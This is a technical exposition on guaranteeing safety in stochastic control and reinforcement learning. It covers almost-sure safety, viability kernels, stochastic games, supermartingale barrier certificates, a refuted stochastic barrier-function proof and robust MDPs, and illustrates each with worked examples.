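A drone that misses the trees in 999 flights out of 1,000 has a safety probability of 0.999, and whether that is enough depends on how much harm a crash could do. If the drone must be safe with probability one, the controller has to prepare for every gust that can occur, as if an opponent chose the wind. In a finite model, treating the wind this way is exact, because safety with probability one depends only on which next states are possible, not how likely they are.

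### Possible outcomes instead of probabilities

A run that fails does so after finitely many steps. The probability of its path up to the failure is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. A policy that fails with probability zero therefore has no possible path to failure. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) notes that almost-sure and sure safety coincide even if the agent sees only part of the state.

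Reaching a goal is different, because a run that misses its goal must go on forever, and its probability, a product of infinitely many positive factors, can be zero. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a deck that lacks one card. A player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like before naming the missing card. Waiting until 51 different cards have appeared wins with probability one, although it is possible that one of those 51 never appears. If the deck instead contains one card twice and the player must name it, they can guess the card that has appeared most often. Longer sampling brings the chance of winning as close to one as desired, but never to one.

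If policies can bring the probability of staying safe arbitrarily close to one, then some policy makes that probability exactly one. *Revelations* (2024) proves this, including for partly hidden states.

The answer also stays the same if the probabilities are slightly wrong. *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (2009) points out this advantage for all questions about whether an event has probability zero or one. In the four-state example, changing q from 1/10 to 1/2 or to one in a billion makes no difference, but changing it to zero does. An engineer therefore needs an accurate list of the possible transitions, including the rare ones. If the agent knows only that one of several lists is correct, each transition it observes can rule some of them out. Chatterjee and colleagues show that deciding whether almost-sure safety is achievable is then PSPACE-complete, so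 no fast general method is known.

With a single known list, the expectation drops out of the recursion:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of min over possible s₁ of V(s₁) }

This recursion is exact because the lowest margin over all moments and outcomes is the same whether we minimize over moments or outcomes first. The maximum keeps it exact too, since the agent sees s₁ before it acts again. As in a deterministic system, the correct solution is the largest one, which we find by starting from g and iterating downwards. V(s) is then the highest margin that some policy can hold on every possible run, and it is non-negative exactly where almost-sure safety is achievable.

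In the four-state example, the middle state has value min{4, min{6, −3}} = −3, and the start has value min{1, −3} = −3. These values hold for every positive q. With q = 1/10, the expected worst margin is 0.6 and the safety probability is 0.9, but the start is not almost surely safe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of minimum for policies that choose actions at random. It defines the safety value of a pair of policies, one for the agent and one for an opponent, as the lowest margin on any trajectory the pair can produce. The system is deterministic once both have acted, so the safety value involves no expectation.

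### Building the viability kernel

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure for all time, whatever the disturbance does. In a finite model we can construct it by elimination:

1. Start with the set S₀ of all states with g(s) ≥ 0.
2. From Sₖ, keep only the states that have at least one action whose possible next states all lie in Sₖ. Call the result Sₖ₊₁.
3. Stop when a round removes nothing.

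Every round before the last removes at least one state, so the procedure ends. Each remaining state has an action that keeps the system in the remaining set, so choosing such an action at every step avoids failure forever.

Conversely, no policy can make a removed state safe. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability in the model. From a state removed in the first round, every action leads to failure at the next step with probability at least p. From a state removed in a later round k, every action leads with probability at least p to a state removed earlier, so the probability of failure within k steps is at least pᵏ. Therefore, policies can't bring the probability of staying safe from a given state arbitrarily close to one unless some policy reaches one.

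In the four-state example, S₀ contains the start, the middle state and the good end. The first round removes the middle state because the bad end can follow it. The second round removes the start because it always leads to the middle state. Only the good end remains, whether q is 1/10 or 1/2.

Rao and colleagues construct a kernel by elimination for a cart that must stay within 1 unit of the centre of a track and can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most 1. Their grid has 60,379 states and nine actions. In continuous time, a cart with position x and velocity v is in the kernel if both x and its earliest stopping point, x + v|v|/2, lie between −1 and 1. A cart at 0.5 that moves outwards at speed 1 can stop exactly at the limit. At speed 1.2 it would stop at 1.22 at the earliest, so it is already outside the kernel.

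### How small risks add up

Suppose every step carries a failure probability of at least e, whatever the agent does. The probability of surviving n steps is then at most

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is one in a million, at most about 37% of runs survive a million steps. A controller that acts 50 times a second takes a million steps in less than six hours. To keep 99.9% of its runs safe, it would have to stop after about 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds.

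As n grows, the bound goes to zero, so every such system eventually fails with probability one. A system can have a positive probability of never failing only if its risk per step shrinks fast enough. For example, if the risks at successive steps are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the runs never fail.

Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so it can carry the system into any failure region of positive size in a single step. For example, a drone might return to a point 10 metres from a tree after every gust, with each gust moving it by a normally distributed distance with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The chance of hitting the tree at any one step is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. At 50 steps a second, the average wait for a collision is thousands of times the age of the universe. Yet the kernel is empty, just as it would be if the drone hovered 1 metre from the tree. The bound also means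 that no barrier function, a type of safety certificate, can guarantee that such a drone stays safe almost surely for all time.

### Putting a limit on the noise

The usual reply is to choose a bounded set of disturbances and build the kernel as if an opponent could pick any of them. We then attach a probability to the bound. If the noise leaves the set with probability at most ε at each step, it stays inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − Nε, and a system that starts in the kernel is safe for that long with at least the same probability. If the steps are independent, the bound improves to (1 − ε)ᴺ. For normally distributed noise it gives:

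| Largest disturbance allowed for | Chance of exceeding it in one step | Guarantee for 1,000 steps | Guarantee for 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 6.7% | Almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.0063% | 94% | Almost 0 |
| 5 | 0.00006% | 99.94% | 56% |
| 6 | 0.0000002% | 99.9998% | 99.8% |

A larger bound gives a higher probability but a smaller kernel. Suppose the drone now hovers midway between two trees 8 metres apart. Its kernel contains the midpoint if we allow for gusts of up to 3 metres, but is empty if we allow for 5. The probabilities also depend on the tails of the distribution, where data are scarce. If large gusts are more common than the normal distribution predicts, the guaranteed probabilities are too high.

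In the four-state example, we can treat the move to the bad end as a disturbance outside the bound. The kernel then contains every state except the bad end, and the guarantee equals the exact safety probability, 1 − q. Usually the guarantee is lower than the exact probability, because a disturbance can exceed the bound without causing a failure.

### Games in which chance and an opponent both act

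Some disturbances respond to what the agent does. A driver trying to lose a pursuing drone is an opponent, but the air around the drone is not. Treating both as random underestimates the driver, while treating both as opponents may leave no safe states.

Stochastic games model the two separately. Shapley introduced them in 1953, as *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* recounts. At each step both players choose an action, and chance then selects the next state from a distribution that depends on both choices. For discounted sums, the value satisfies

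v(s) = val over a and d of { r(s, a, d) + γE[v(s₁)] }

Here d is the opponent's action, and "val" is the highest average that the agent can guarantee when both sides choose simultaneously and may randomise. Suppose a penalty taker scores exactly when the goalkeeper dives to the wrong side. If the kicker picks each side with equal probability, the chance of scoring is one half whichever way the goalkeeper dives. If the goalkeeper could see the kick before diving, the guarantee would be zero. When the opponent sees the agent's action before choosing, val becomes the maximum over a of the minimum over d.

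We can average over chance inside this formula, as in the additive Bellman equation, because the score is affine and increasing in the continuation value. Raising every continuation value by c raises the value of the game by γc, which makes the operator a contraction. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Shapley with the first proof that both players have stationary strategies from which neither gains by deviating.

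Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues (2011), in *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games*, extend the reach-avoid probability to such a game. They let the opponent see the agent's action before choosing, which is the cautious assumption. With G as the goal and K as the safe set, the recursion is

Rₖ₊₁(s) = 1_G(s) + 1_K∖G(s) · max over a of min over d of E[Rₖ(s₁)]

Results for additive games do not directly cover this score, because it is a sum of products of indicators. The recursion still holds because of the product form. In a safe state outside the goal, the current factor is 1, so the score equals the expected score from the next state. In a goal or failure state, the score is already settled. Both players can therefore optimise step by step.

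Kamgarpour and colleagues prove that the recursion gives the highest probability of success that the agent can guarantee over a fixed horizon. The agent has a deterministic policy that achieves at least this probability against every opponent, and the opponent has a strategy that holds every agent to at most this probability. The proof requires the transition probabilities to vary continuously with both players' actions, a condition that finite sets of actions always meet. (An opponent who picks the transition probabilities themselves leads to robust MDPs.)

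In one example, a quadrotor has to hover above a moving ground vehicle without getting too far away or moving too fast relative to it. The vehicle may choose any acceleration up to 0.4 m/s² along each axis, while normally distributed noise represents actuator errors and model inaccuracy. The result is a map of starting positions and speeds. For the axis shown, a quadrotor starting anywhere inside the map's 80% contour has at least an 80% chance of safely reaching the hover region within one second, however the vehicle accelerates within its limit. Outside the hover region, a 100% guarantee is impossible because the noise is unbounded. The calculation used a grid of 61 × 41 points for each axis, and the computation such grids require grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

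### A critic that averages and a kernel that does not

The operator that Rao and colleagues published in October 2026 combines an opponent, chance and a task. It uses two learned functions. The safety critic C estimates how safe each action is under the current policy, and the joint value Q ranks the actions. Leaving out the opponent, the formulas are:

C(s, a) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{ g(s), E[C(s₁, a₁)] }

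Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{r, g(s)} + γ min{ r + E[max over a′ of Q(s₁, a′)], C(s, a) }

Here a₁ is the action the policy takes in s₁. Rewards are never negative. The critic caps the joint value, so a sufficiently negative critic value makes an action look worse than any safe one, regardless of its task reward.

Rao and colleagues define the viability kernel in words as the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure for all time, and in a formula as the set of states where some policy has a non-negative safety value against every disturbance. These definitions can differ for random systems. In the four-state example with q = 1/10, the start and middle states satisfy the formula but not the verbal definition. The proofs need the verbal definition because they rely on the assumption that every state in the kernel has an action that keeps the next state in the kernel with probability one.

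The safety theorem also relies on the paper's Assumption 3, which requires the critic to be negative, by at least some fixed amount, for every action that could take the system out of the kernel. If a disturbance can push the system out, the critic must be negative for only one such disturbance per state and action.

To test whether the recursion implies this, we have to add a safe action to the example, since the kernel otherwise contains only the good end, which has no dangerous actions. Let the agent either wait at the middle state, where the margin is 4, or go on as before. The kernel now contains the start, the middle state and the good end. Going on leaves it with probability q. The critic's values at the two ends are 6 and −3, so its value for going on when q = 1/10 is

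(1 − γ) × 4 + γ min{4, 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−3)} = 4

since the average, 5.1, is above 4. Waiting also has the value 4. The critic gives the same value to an action that never fails and one that fails in a tenth of runs, so the recursion does not imply Assumption 3. With q = 1/2 and γ = 0.99, going on still has a positive value, about 1.5.

The theorem also requires multiplying all margins by a large number K, but this cannot help, because it turns 4 into 4K, which is still positive. Making only the failure margin more negative could work. With γ close to 1, that margin would have to be below about −54 if q = 1/10, and below about −6 million if q is one in a million. Replacing the average with a minimum over possible next states gives 4 − 7γ, which is negative for any γ above 4/7. A learning agent can use this minimum only if it knows that the rare transition exists.

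Rao and colleagues explain that they assume the condition instead of proving it because a dangerous action can lead outside the kernel, where nothing constrains the values. A safe action leads only to states in the kernel, where their other conditions already constrain the values. Their proof that the critic is non-negative for safe actions is therefore complete, but the exclusion of dangerous actions is a premise of the theorem.

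If that premise holds, K is large enough, and the initial values already come close to separating safe from dangerous actions, then by the theorem, learning preserves the separation. The resulting policy keeps the next state in the kernel with probability one at every step. The probability of staying in the kernel forever is therefore also one, so the policy is safe almost surely. This last inference is correct for random systems, but it relies on the separation of actions, not on the critic's average.

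The joint value sometimes rules out a dangerous action even when the critic does not. Suppose that continuing earns 1, all other rewards are 0, and γ = 0.99. The bad end has a joint value of −3K, so with q = 1/10 continuing is worth 1 − 0.297K. With K = 1 the agent continues and fails in a tenth of runs, but with K above about 3.4 it waits. K acts as a penalty for failure, and it must be larger when failure is rarer to make the agent wait. If q were one in a million, K would have to exceed about 337,000.

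### Results in simulation

Rao and colleagues tested a neural-network version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated walking, running and balancing tasks in which a learned opponent pushed the robot's torso. They trained five policies per task and ran each policy for 300 episodes. In seven tasks, the average number of violations per episode rounded to 0.00. The highest average was 0.03, for a hopping robot, or about 45 violations in 1,500 episodes.

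JointSAC also earned the highest reward in six tasks. In four others, every method that earned more had more violations. In the remaining task, balancing a pendulum, two methods earned marginally more without any violations. A safety filter, which overrides the task policy only when an action looks unsafe, likewise had zero violations in seven tasks, including the hopping robot, where it earned about a third of JointSAC's reward.

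These are strong results for a method that learns the task and safety together, but they provide little evidence about Assumption 3. The physics simulator, MuJoCo, is deterministic once the state, action and push are fixed, so the critic's averaging is unlikely to hide a failure. The same is true of the cart on the track, which Rao and colleagues solved exactly, without neural networks. No version of their method violated the safety limit there. With K = 20,000, the method matched the best return that any safe policy can achieve, but with K = 10,000 it fell short by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.30 for a simple method that picks the safe action that looks best for the task.

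The earlier 1% bound on the failure probability of a policy with no violations in 300 episodes holds only against the opponent that policy faced. Rao and colleagues chose pushes strong enough to be challenging, and report that any stronger pushes caused many violations for all methods. They do not claim safety during training, which would require a safe starting point and a safe way to explore. They also acknowledge that neural networks break the strict guarantee, and that the method assumes a well-defined margin and a fully visible state. A large K, they add, can make learning unstable, and K needs tuning by trial and error.

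## What can a condition on averages guarantee about a whole trajectory?

Suppose a gambler enters a casino with €10 and can't borrow. If no game favours the player, the chance of ever holding €100 is at most one in ten, whatever the gambler plays and for however long. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at €100 would leave with more than €10 on average, which is impossible in such a casino. The same argument works for a drone if we replace the money with a measure of danger. A condition on how the danger changes on average in one step then limits the probability that it ever gets too high.

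### Ville's inequality

A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its present value. The gambler's money is an example. Ville's inequality concerns a supermartingale B₀, B₁, B₂, … that starts at a known value B₀ and is never negative. For any level L > 0,

P(Bₜ ≥ L for some t) ≤ B₀/L

The proof has three steps:

1. Freeze the process when it first reaches L. It is still a supermartingale, because it moves as before until then and stays constant afterwards. Its average after n steps is therefore at most B₀.
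2. In every run that has reached L by step n, the frozen process is at L or above. In all other runs it is at least 0. Its average is therefore at least L times the probability of reaching L by step n.
3. Combining the two bounds, the probability of reaching L by step n is at most B₀/L. This holds for every n, so the probability of ever reaching L is also at most B₀/L.

Step 2 needs the process to be non-negative. A gambler with unlimited credit who bets €1 at a time on a fair coin will almost surely reach €100 at some point. The average stays at €10 because the runs that have not yet reached €100 include large debts.

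Even though Ville's inequality holds, the average of the highest holding can exceed the highest average holding. Suppose the gambler starts with €1 and stakes everything on every toss of a fair coin. The average holding is €1 at every moment, but the average of the highest holding is infinite, because the highest holding is €1 with probability 1/2, €2 with probability 1/4, €4 with probability 1/8 and so on, and each case adds €0.50 to the average. Ville's inequality only gives an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching a given level. For €8 the bound is 1/8, which is exact. For €5 it is 1/5, although the true probability is 1/8, because this gambler can only pass €5 by reaching €8.

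### Building a certificate

For a system with a fixed policy, a barrier certificate is a function B on the states that meets three conditions:

- B(s) ≥ 0 at every state.
- B(s) ≥ 1 at every failure state.
- E[B(s₁)] ≤ B(s) at every safe state.

If we freeze each run at its first failure, B is a non-negative supermartingale along the run. By Ville's inequality with L = 1, the probability that a run from s ever fails is then at most B(s), even though the conditions on B involve only one step at a time.

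In the four-state example with q = 1/10, the margin g never falls on average. It goes from 1 to 4, and then to an average of 5.1. It also never exceeds 6, so 6 − g is a non-negative supermartingale. Dividing 6 − g by 9, its value at the bad end, gives a certificate. The last column of the table gives a better one.

| State | (6 − g)/9 | Smallest certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5/9 | q |
| Middle | 2/9 | q |
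| Good end | 0 | 0 |
| Bad end | 1 | 1 |

The certificate based on the margin bounds the failure probability by 5/9, or about 0.56, although the exact probability is 0.1. With q = 1/2 it is not a certificate, because the average next value at the middle state is 1/2, which exceeds 2/9.

The smallest certificate gives the exact failure probability for every q. No certificate can have a lower value at the start, because every certificate is at least 1 at the bad end and at least 0 at the good end, so it must be at least q at the middle state and therefore at the start. If we allowed −1 at the good end, the value at the middle state could be 2q − 1. With q = 1/10, this would give an upper bound of −0.8 on the failure probability, which is invalid because probabilities can't be negative.

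### When a certificate exists

In *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, Xue (2024) proved that a certificate with B(s₀) ≤ 1 − ε exists if and only if the probability of staying safe forever from s₀ is at least ε.

The proof starts from the Bellman equation for the failure probability V, which is 1 at failure states and E[V(s₁)] at safe states. A certificate B must be non-negative and satisfy the same equations with "at least" in place of "equals". Applying these conditions n times shows that B(s) is at least the probability of failing within n steps, for every n. V also meets the conditions, so it is itself a certificate.

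The certificate that the theorem constructs is the unknown probability itself, so the theorem does not make certificates easy to find. In practice, a search covers only a limited class of functions, such as polynomials of a given degree, and the best function in that class may give a loose bound.

Spurious solutions of the Bellman equation for V, such as the constant 1, don't invalidate a safety guarantee, because every non-negative solution is at least the true failure probability. A guarantee of reaching a goal needs a lower bound on the probability of reaching it, so a solution that is too high can give a false guarantee. For example, if a robot stays parked forever at a safe place outside its goal, the value 1 satisfies v(s) = E[v(s₁)] there, although the robot never arrives.

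Xue gives two ways to exclude such solutions. One assumes that the system almost surely either reaches the goal or fails in finite time, which is true if the safe set is bounded and the noise is additive and normally distributed. The other uses the discounted certificate from the section on exact probabilities, and requires the threshold to be strictly below the true probability of success.

### Allowing a small rise at every step

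For the earlier machine with a 1% risk of failure at every step, every certificate has a value of at least 1, because the machine is bound to fail eventually. To get a useful bound over N steps, we can let the average rise by a constant c at each step:

E[B(s₁)] ≤ B(s) + c

The probability of failing within N steps is then at most B(s₀) + cN. To prove this, we add the remaining allowance, c(N − t), to Bₜ. The sum is a non-negative supermartingale up to step N that starts at B(s₀) + cN and is at least 1 if the system fails. Steinhardt and Tedrake (2012) developed this approach under the name c-martingales, drawing on earlier work by Kushner.

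For the machine, let B be 0 while it works and 1 once it has failed, with c = 0.01. The bound is close to the exact probability at first but soon becomes useless:

| Steps | Bound, N/100 | Exact failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.63 |

The bound can also be loose if the risk is concentrated in a few steps. In the four-state example with q = 1/10, let B be 1 at the bad end and 0 elsewhere. The middle state requires c = 0.1, so the bound is N/10. It adds 0.1 for every step, although only one step is risky, so it is 0.2 after two steps and reaches 1 after ten.

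*Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (Xue, 2024) also lets the average grow by a fixed factor at each step, and derives both upper and lower bounds on the failure probability. If the two are close, neither is very loose.

### Certificates as bounds on a recursion

We can prove the bound B(s₀) + cN without supermartingales. Let Fₖ(s) be the exact probability of failing within k steps. We show by induction that Fₖ ≤ B + ck at every state. For k = 0 this is true, because F₀ is 1 at failure states and 0 elsewhere. If it holds for k, then at a safe state

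Fₖ₊₁(s) = E[Fₖ(s₁)] ≤ E[B(s₁)] + ck ≤ B(s) + c(k + 1)

At a failure state, Fₖ₊₁ is 1, which is at most B(s). The certificate therefore stays above the exact recursion at every stage.

*On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) uses this argument for a more general condition, E[B(s₁)] ≤ B(s)/α + β. This condition covers the constant rise above (α = 1) and certificates whose average shrinks by a factor before the constant is added. For the machine, α = 1/0.99 and β = 0.01 give a bound of 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is the exact failure probability.

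The induction also shows where earlier conditions were stricter than necessary. At a failure state the exact probability is 1, so the bound there only has to stay at 1 or above. Earlier methods ensured this by restricting α and β. Chen and colleagues show that the bound at a failure state either never rises or never falls as the number of steps grows, so it is enough to check it at zero steps and at the full horizon. The relaxed conditions gave tighter bounds than the standard c-martingale conditions in one of their two examples and identical bounds in the other.

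The example with tighter bounds also shows how much the choice of function matters. At each step, a number x becomes (w − 0.5)x, where w is uniform between −1 and 1. x starts at −0.9, and the system fails if x leaves the interval from −1 to 1. The exact probability of failing within 50 steps is 0.2321. One step multiplies the average of x² by 0.58, so x² is a certificate, and it gives a bound of 0.81. The factor for x⁴ is 0.76, and the bound is 0.66. The factor for x⁶ is 1.22, so x⁶ is not a certificate.

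These bounds are loose partly because the functions are larger than necessary at failure states. The first step can take the system as far as 1.35, where x⁴ is about 3.3, but a value of 1 there is enough for a certificate. Chen and colleagues search for better polynomials by computer, using sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares. This method requires the system's dynamics to be polynomial too.

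### Certificates learned by neural networks

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, train a policy and a certificate together as two neural networks. The certificate guarantees that the system reaches a goal without failing first, with probability at least p. Its function V, which they call a reach-avoid supermartingale, must meet four conditions:

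1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 at every initial state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every failure state.
4. Outside the goal, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its average falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 at each step.

By Ville's inequality, V reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. If p = 0.9, the system can fail only if V reaches 10, which happens with probability at most 0.1. The strict decrease rules out the parked robot, because a non-negative function can't keep falling by ε on average forever. Therefore either the system reaches the goal or V reaches 1/(1 − p), after at most 1/ε steps on average. In the four-state example with q = 1/10 and the good end as the goal, the probability of success is exactly 0.9, and suitable functions V certify every p below that.

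A network that meets the conditions on its training data may violate them elsewhere. Žikelić and colleagues therefore alternate between learning and verification. The verifier divides the state space into a grid and checks a stricter version of condition 4 at the grid points. Passing this check guarantees condition 4 between the grid points too, because there are known bounds on how fast the dynamics and both networks can change from one state to another. For conditions 2 and 3, the verifier bounds V over whole grid cells. If a check fails, the algorithm adds the states where it failed to the training data and uses a finer grid in the next round.

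They tested the method on three tasks, with a time limit of three hours. For comparison, they adapted an earlier method that learns a certificate for reaching the goal and considers safety only afterwards. The table gives the highest success probability that each method verified.

| Task | Goal first, safety afterwards | Goal and safety together |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
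| Inverted pendulum with noise | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Steering past two obstacles | No certificate | 90.4% |

Unlike the success rates that Pan and colleagues measured, these percentages are proven lower bounds, so the policies may succeed more often.

The method can also repair a weak policy. When Žikelić and colleagues initially trained the policies for 20 rounds instead of 100 and then kept the policies fixed, they found no certificate for any task. When they let the policy change along with the certificate, they verified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but still found no certificate for the pendulum.

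The guarantee assumes known dynamics, a known noise distribution, and a bounded region that the system never leaves, whatever the noise. Xue objects that many systems have no such region. The method can't certify p = 1 if there are failure states, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite.

Much less can be guaranteed from samples alone. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, consider long-term guarantees generally infeasible if the dynamics and the noise are unknown and there is no limit on how abruptly the system can change. They instead certify, with a chosen confidence, that from most of the safe set, measured by volume, the next state is safe with high probability. If the remaining states make up only 1% of the volume but the policy keeps returning to them, the certificate guarantees little about the system's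 trajectories.

### A refuted claim of almost-sure safety

A condition on averages can seem to promise more than a probability bound. In continuous time, the safety margin h changes through a drift μ, its average rate of change, and through noise of strength σ. Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, the preprint of a paper published in 2021, requires the controller to ensure that

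μ ≥ −h whenever h > 0

Without noise, this condition guarantees safety because the margin shrinks no faster than h₀e⁻ᵗ, which never reaches zero. Clark claimed that with noise, the condition still keeps the system safe forever with probability one.

Clark himself helped to refute this claim in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023). The counterexample is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose displacement after time t is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance t. The position x is the margin, so the system fails when x becomes negative. The drift is 0, which is at least −x for every positive x, so the condition holds. But a path that starts at 1 reaches zero by time 1 with probability 32% and by time 100 with probability 92%. It almost surely becomes negative eventually, so the probability of staying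 safe forever is zero.

The four-state example shows the same problem in discrete time. There the condition requires that the average next margin not be negative. With q = 1/2, it holds at every safe state, including the middle one, where the average is 1.5, yet half of the runs fail.

The original proof compares h with a simpler process U, which starts at a small number θ no larger than the starting margin. U moves with the same noise as h but with drift −θ while h is below θ, and stays constant while h is above θ. The drift of h is at least −θ whenever h is between 0 and θ, so it seems that U can never rise above h. By time t, U falls by at most θt on average, and an inequality similar to Ville's shows that the probability that U has fallen below −ε by then is at most θt/ε. Since θ can be as small as we like, h would almost surely never fall below −ε, for any ε > 0.

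To show that U never rises above h, Clark used induction over the successive times at which h crosses θ. If the claim holds up to one crossing, it holds up to the next. This covers all time only if the crossing times grow without limit. But once Brownian motion touches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any interval that follows, however short. Apart from the initial time zero, all the crossing times in the list therefore coincide, as So and colleagues show, and the induction does not extend past the first touch.

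The proof in effect leaves out a Jensen gap. According to the proof, U is never above h or θ, and therefore never above min{h, θ}. Suppose h is a Brownian motion that starts at θ. At time 1 the average of h is still θ, but the average of min{h, θ} has fallen by 1/√(2π), about 0.4. The average of U has fallen by at most θ, so if θ is below 1/√(2π), U can't always be at or below min{h, θ}.

The error also affects three other theorems in the original paper that rest on the same result, including one for systems that the controller observes only through noisy sensors. So and colleagues also list five later works that used the almost-sure guarantee.

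The condition does support a weaker guarantee over a limited time. It implies that heᵗ never falls on average while the system is safe. Suppose that h never exceeds M, and freeze each run when its margin reaches zero. At time t, the runs that are still safe have heᵗ at most Meᵗ, and the others have zero, so

P(safe up to time t) ≥ (h₀/M)e⁻ᵗ

If the system starts at half of the maximum margin, the condition on averages guarantees a probability of at least 18% that it stays safe up to time 1, but only 0.3% up to time 5.

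### How strongly the drift must grow near the boundary

The original paper also contains a second condition, based on a function that becomes infinite at the boundary of the safe set, such as 1/h. The condition limits the average growth rate of 1/h to α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So and colleagues could not confirm the original proof, which uses the same induction, but they gave a new proof that the condition guarantees almost-sure safety. Before the system can reach the boundary, 1/h must pass every finite level. Because its average growth is limited, the probability that it passes a level within a given time goes to zero as the level rises.

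Itô's formula, the chain rule for random processes, gives the average growth rate of 1/h as −μ/h² + σ²/h³. The noise term is positive because 1/h is a convex function. For example, if a margin of 0.1 changes to 0.05 or 0.15 with equal probability, its average stays the same, but the average of 1/h rises from 10 to 13.3. Requiring the growth rate to be at most α(h) and multiplying by −h² gives the corrected condition:

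μ − σ²/h ≥ −h²α(h)

The main change from the refuted condition is the term σ²/h. Near the boundary, the right-hand side is almost zero, so the drift away from the boundary must be at least about σ²/h. With σ = 1, this is about 10 at h = 0.1 and 100 at h = 0.01. Brownian motion has no drift, so it fails the condition.

If the noise does not fade near the boundary, the controller therefore needs unlimited force. Even that may not be enough. With σ = 1 and a drift of 1/√h, the push grows without limit as h approaches zero, but the margin still reaches zero with positive probability. So and colleagues show that the ratio of drift to squared noise, μ/σ², must grow fast enough. They consider ratios of the form γ/hᵖ with γ > 0:

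- If p < 1 and the noise stays above some positive level, the margin reaches zero with positive probability.
- If p > 1, or if p = 1 and γ ≥ 1/2, the margin almost surely never reaches zero.

A rough calculation shows why p = 1 is the dividing line. At a distance h from the boundary, noise of strength σ takes a time of about h²/σ² to move the system that far. In that time the drift moves it by μh²/σ², which is comparable to h only if μ/σ² is comparable to 1/h. If μ/σ² grows more slowly than 1/h as h shrinks, the drift has too little time to counter the noise.

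The value 1/2 arises in Brownian motion on a plane, where a particle's distance h to a fixed point has σ = 1 and an outward drift of 1/(2h). The particle almost surely never hits that point. On a line, the distance has no such drift, and the particle does hit the point. The corrected condition requires a ratio of about 1/h near the boundary, twice this threshold, so it is sufficient but not necessary.

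If the noise fades near the boundary, a modest push can be enough. For example, with σ = h, a drift of μ = h satisfies the corrected condition. If the noise does not fade, the guarantee also requires a controller that reacts instantly. A computer that updates its commands 50 times a second holds each push constant until the next update, and Brownian noise can carry the system across the boundary in that time.

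## When can the worst case over uncertain models be taken one step at a time?

Suppose a coin may be bent, and a player wins if two tosses of it give the same result. If the chance of heads is p, the chance of winning is p² + (1 − p)². This is at least 1/2 for every p, so the player has at least an even chance of winning whatever the coin. Taking the worst case separately after each toss gives 0 instead. After a head, the worst coin is one that always lands tails, and after a tail it is one that always lands heads, so the player always loses. The two answers differ because the second calculation lets the coin change depending on the first toss, when the same coin is actually tossed twice.

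The same problem arises in control when engineers estimate transition probabilities from limited data and want a guarantee that holds for every model consistent with the data.

### One model for good, or a new one at every visit

A robust MDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an ambiguity set 𝒫, the set of models against which a decision is meant to hold. For example, 𝒫 might contain all transition probabilities within 0.05 of the observed frequencies. Let R(π, P) be the expected discounted reward of policy π under model P. The goal is the policy with the highest guaranteed return:

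max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

Researchers usually imagine that an opponent called nature sees the policy and then picks the worst model for it.

In the static problem, nature picks one model before the first step and keeps it. In the dynamic problem, nature may pick again at every visit to a state. The bent coin is a static problem. If someone could swap the coin between tosses, the problem would be dynamic, and the player's guarantee would be 0.

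Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, relate this choice to the source of the uncertainty. If the real system is an MDP with unknown probabilities, such as a pump with an unknown but constant failure rate, a fixed model is appropriate. If the system has hidden variables, such as roadworks that affect traffic but are out of the driver's sight, its behaviour seems to the agent to depend on the past, and a nature that responds to the history is a better description.

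### Why independent choices allow a recursion

Suppose that a first step leads to state i with probability pᵢ, and let wᵢ(mᵢ) be the expected score from there on if nature uses model mᵢ for the second step. The ambiguity set is rectangular if nature can choose the probabilities p and the models m₁ to mₙ independently, so that any combination of permitted parts is a permitted whole. Then:

min over (p, m₁, …, mₙ) of Σ pᵢ wᵢ(mᵢ) = min over p of Σ pᵢ min over mᵢ of wᵢ(mᵢ)

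The proof is the same as the earlier one for the agent's choice of a whole rule, except that nature takes the agent's place. The left side is never smaller than the right. Under rectangularity, nature can combine the worst models for the separate states, so the two sides are equal.

The set of models for the bent coin is not rectangular, because the chance of heads must be the same after a head as after a tail. The first half of the proof still applies, so the right side is a lower bound on the true guarantee. Taking the worst model one step at a time can therefore underestimate the guarantee but never overestimate it. The margin recursion with the minimum outside the expectation errs in the opposite direction.

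Repeating the two-stage argument gives the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of E_P[ r + γ v(s₁) ]

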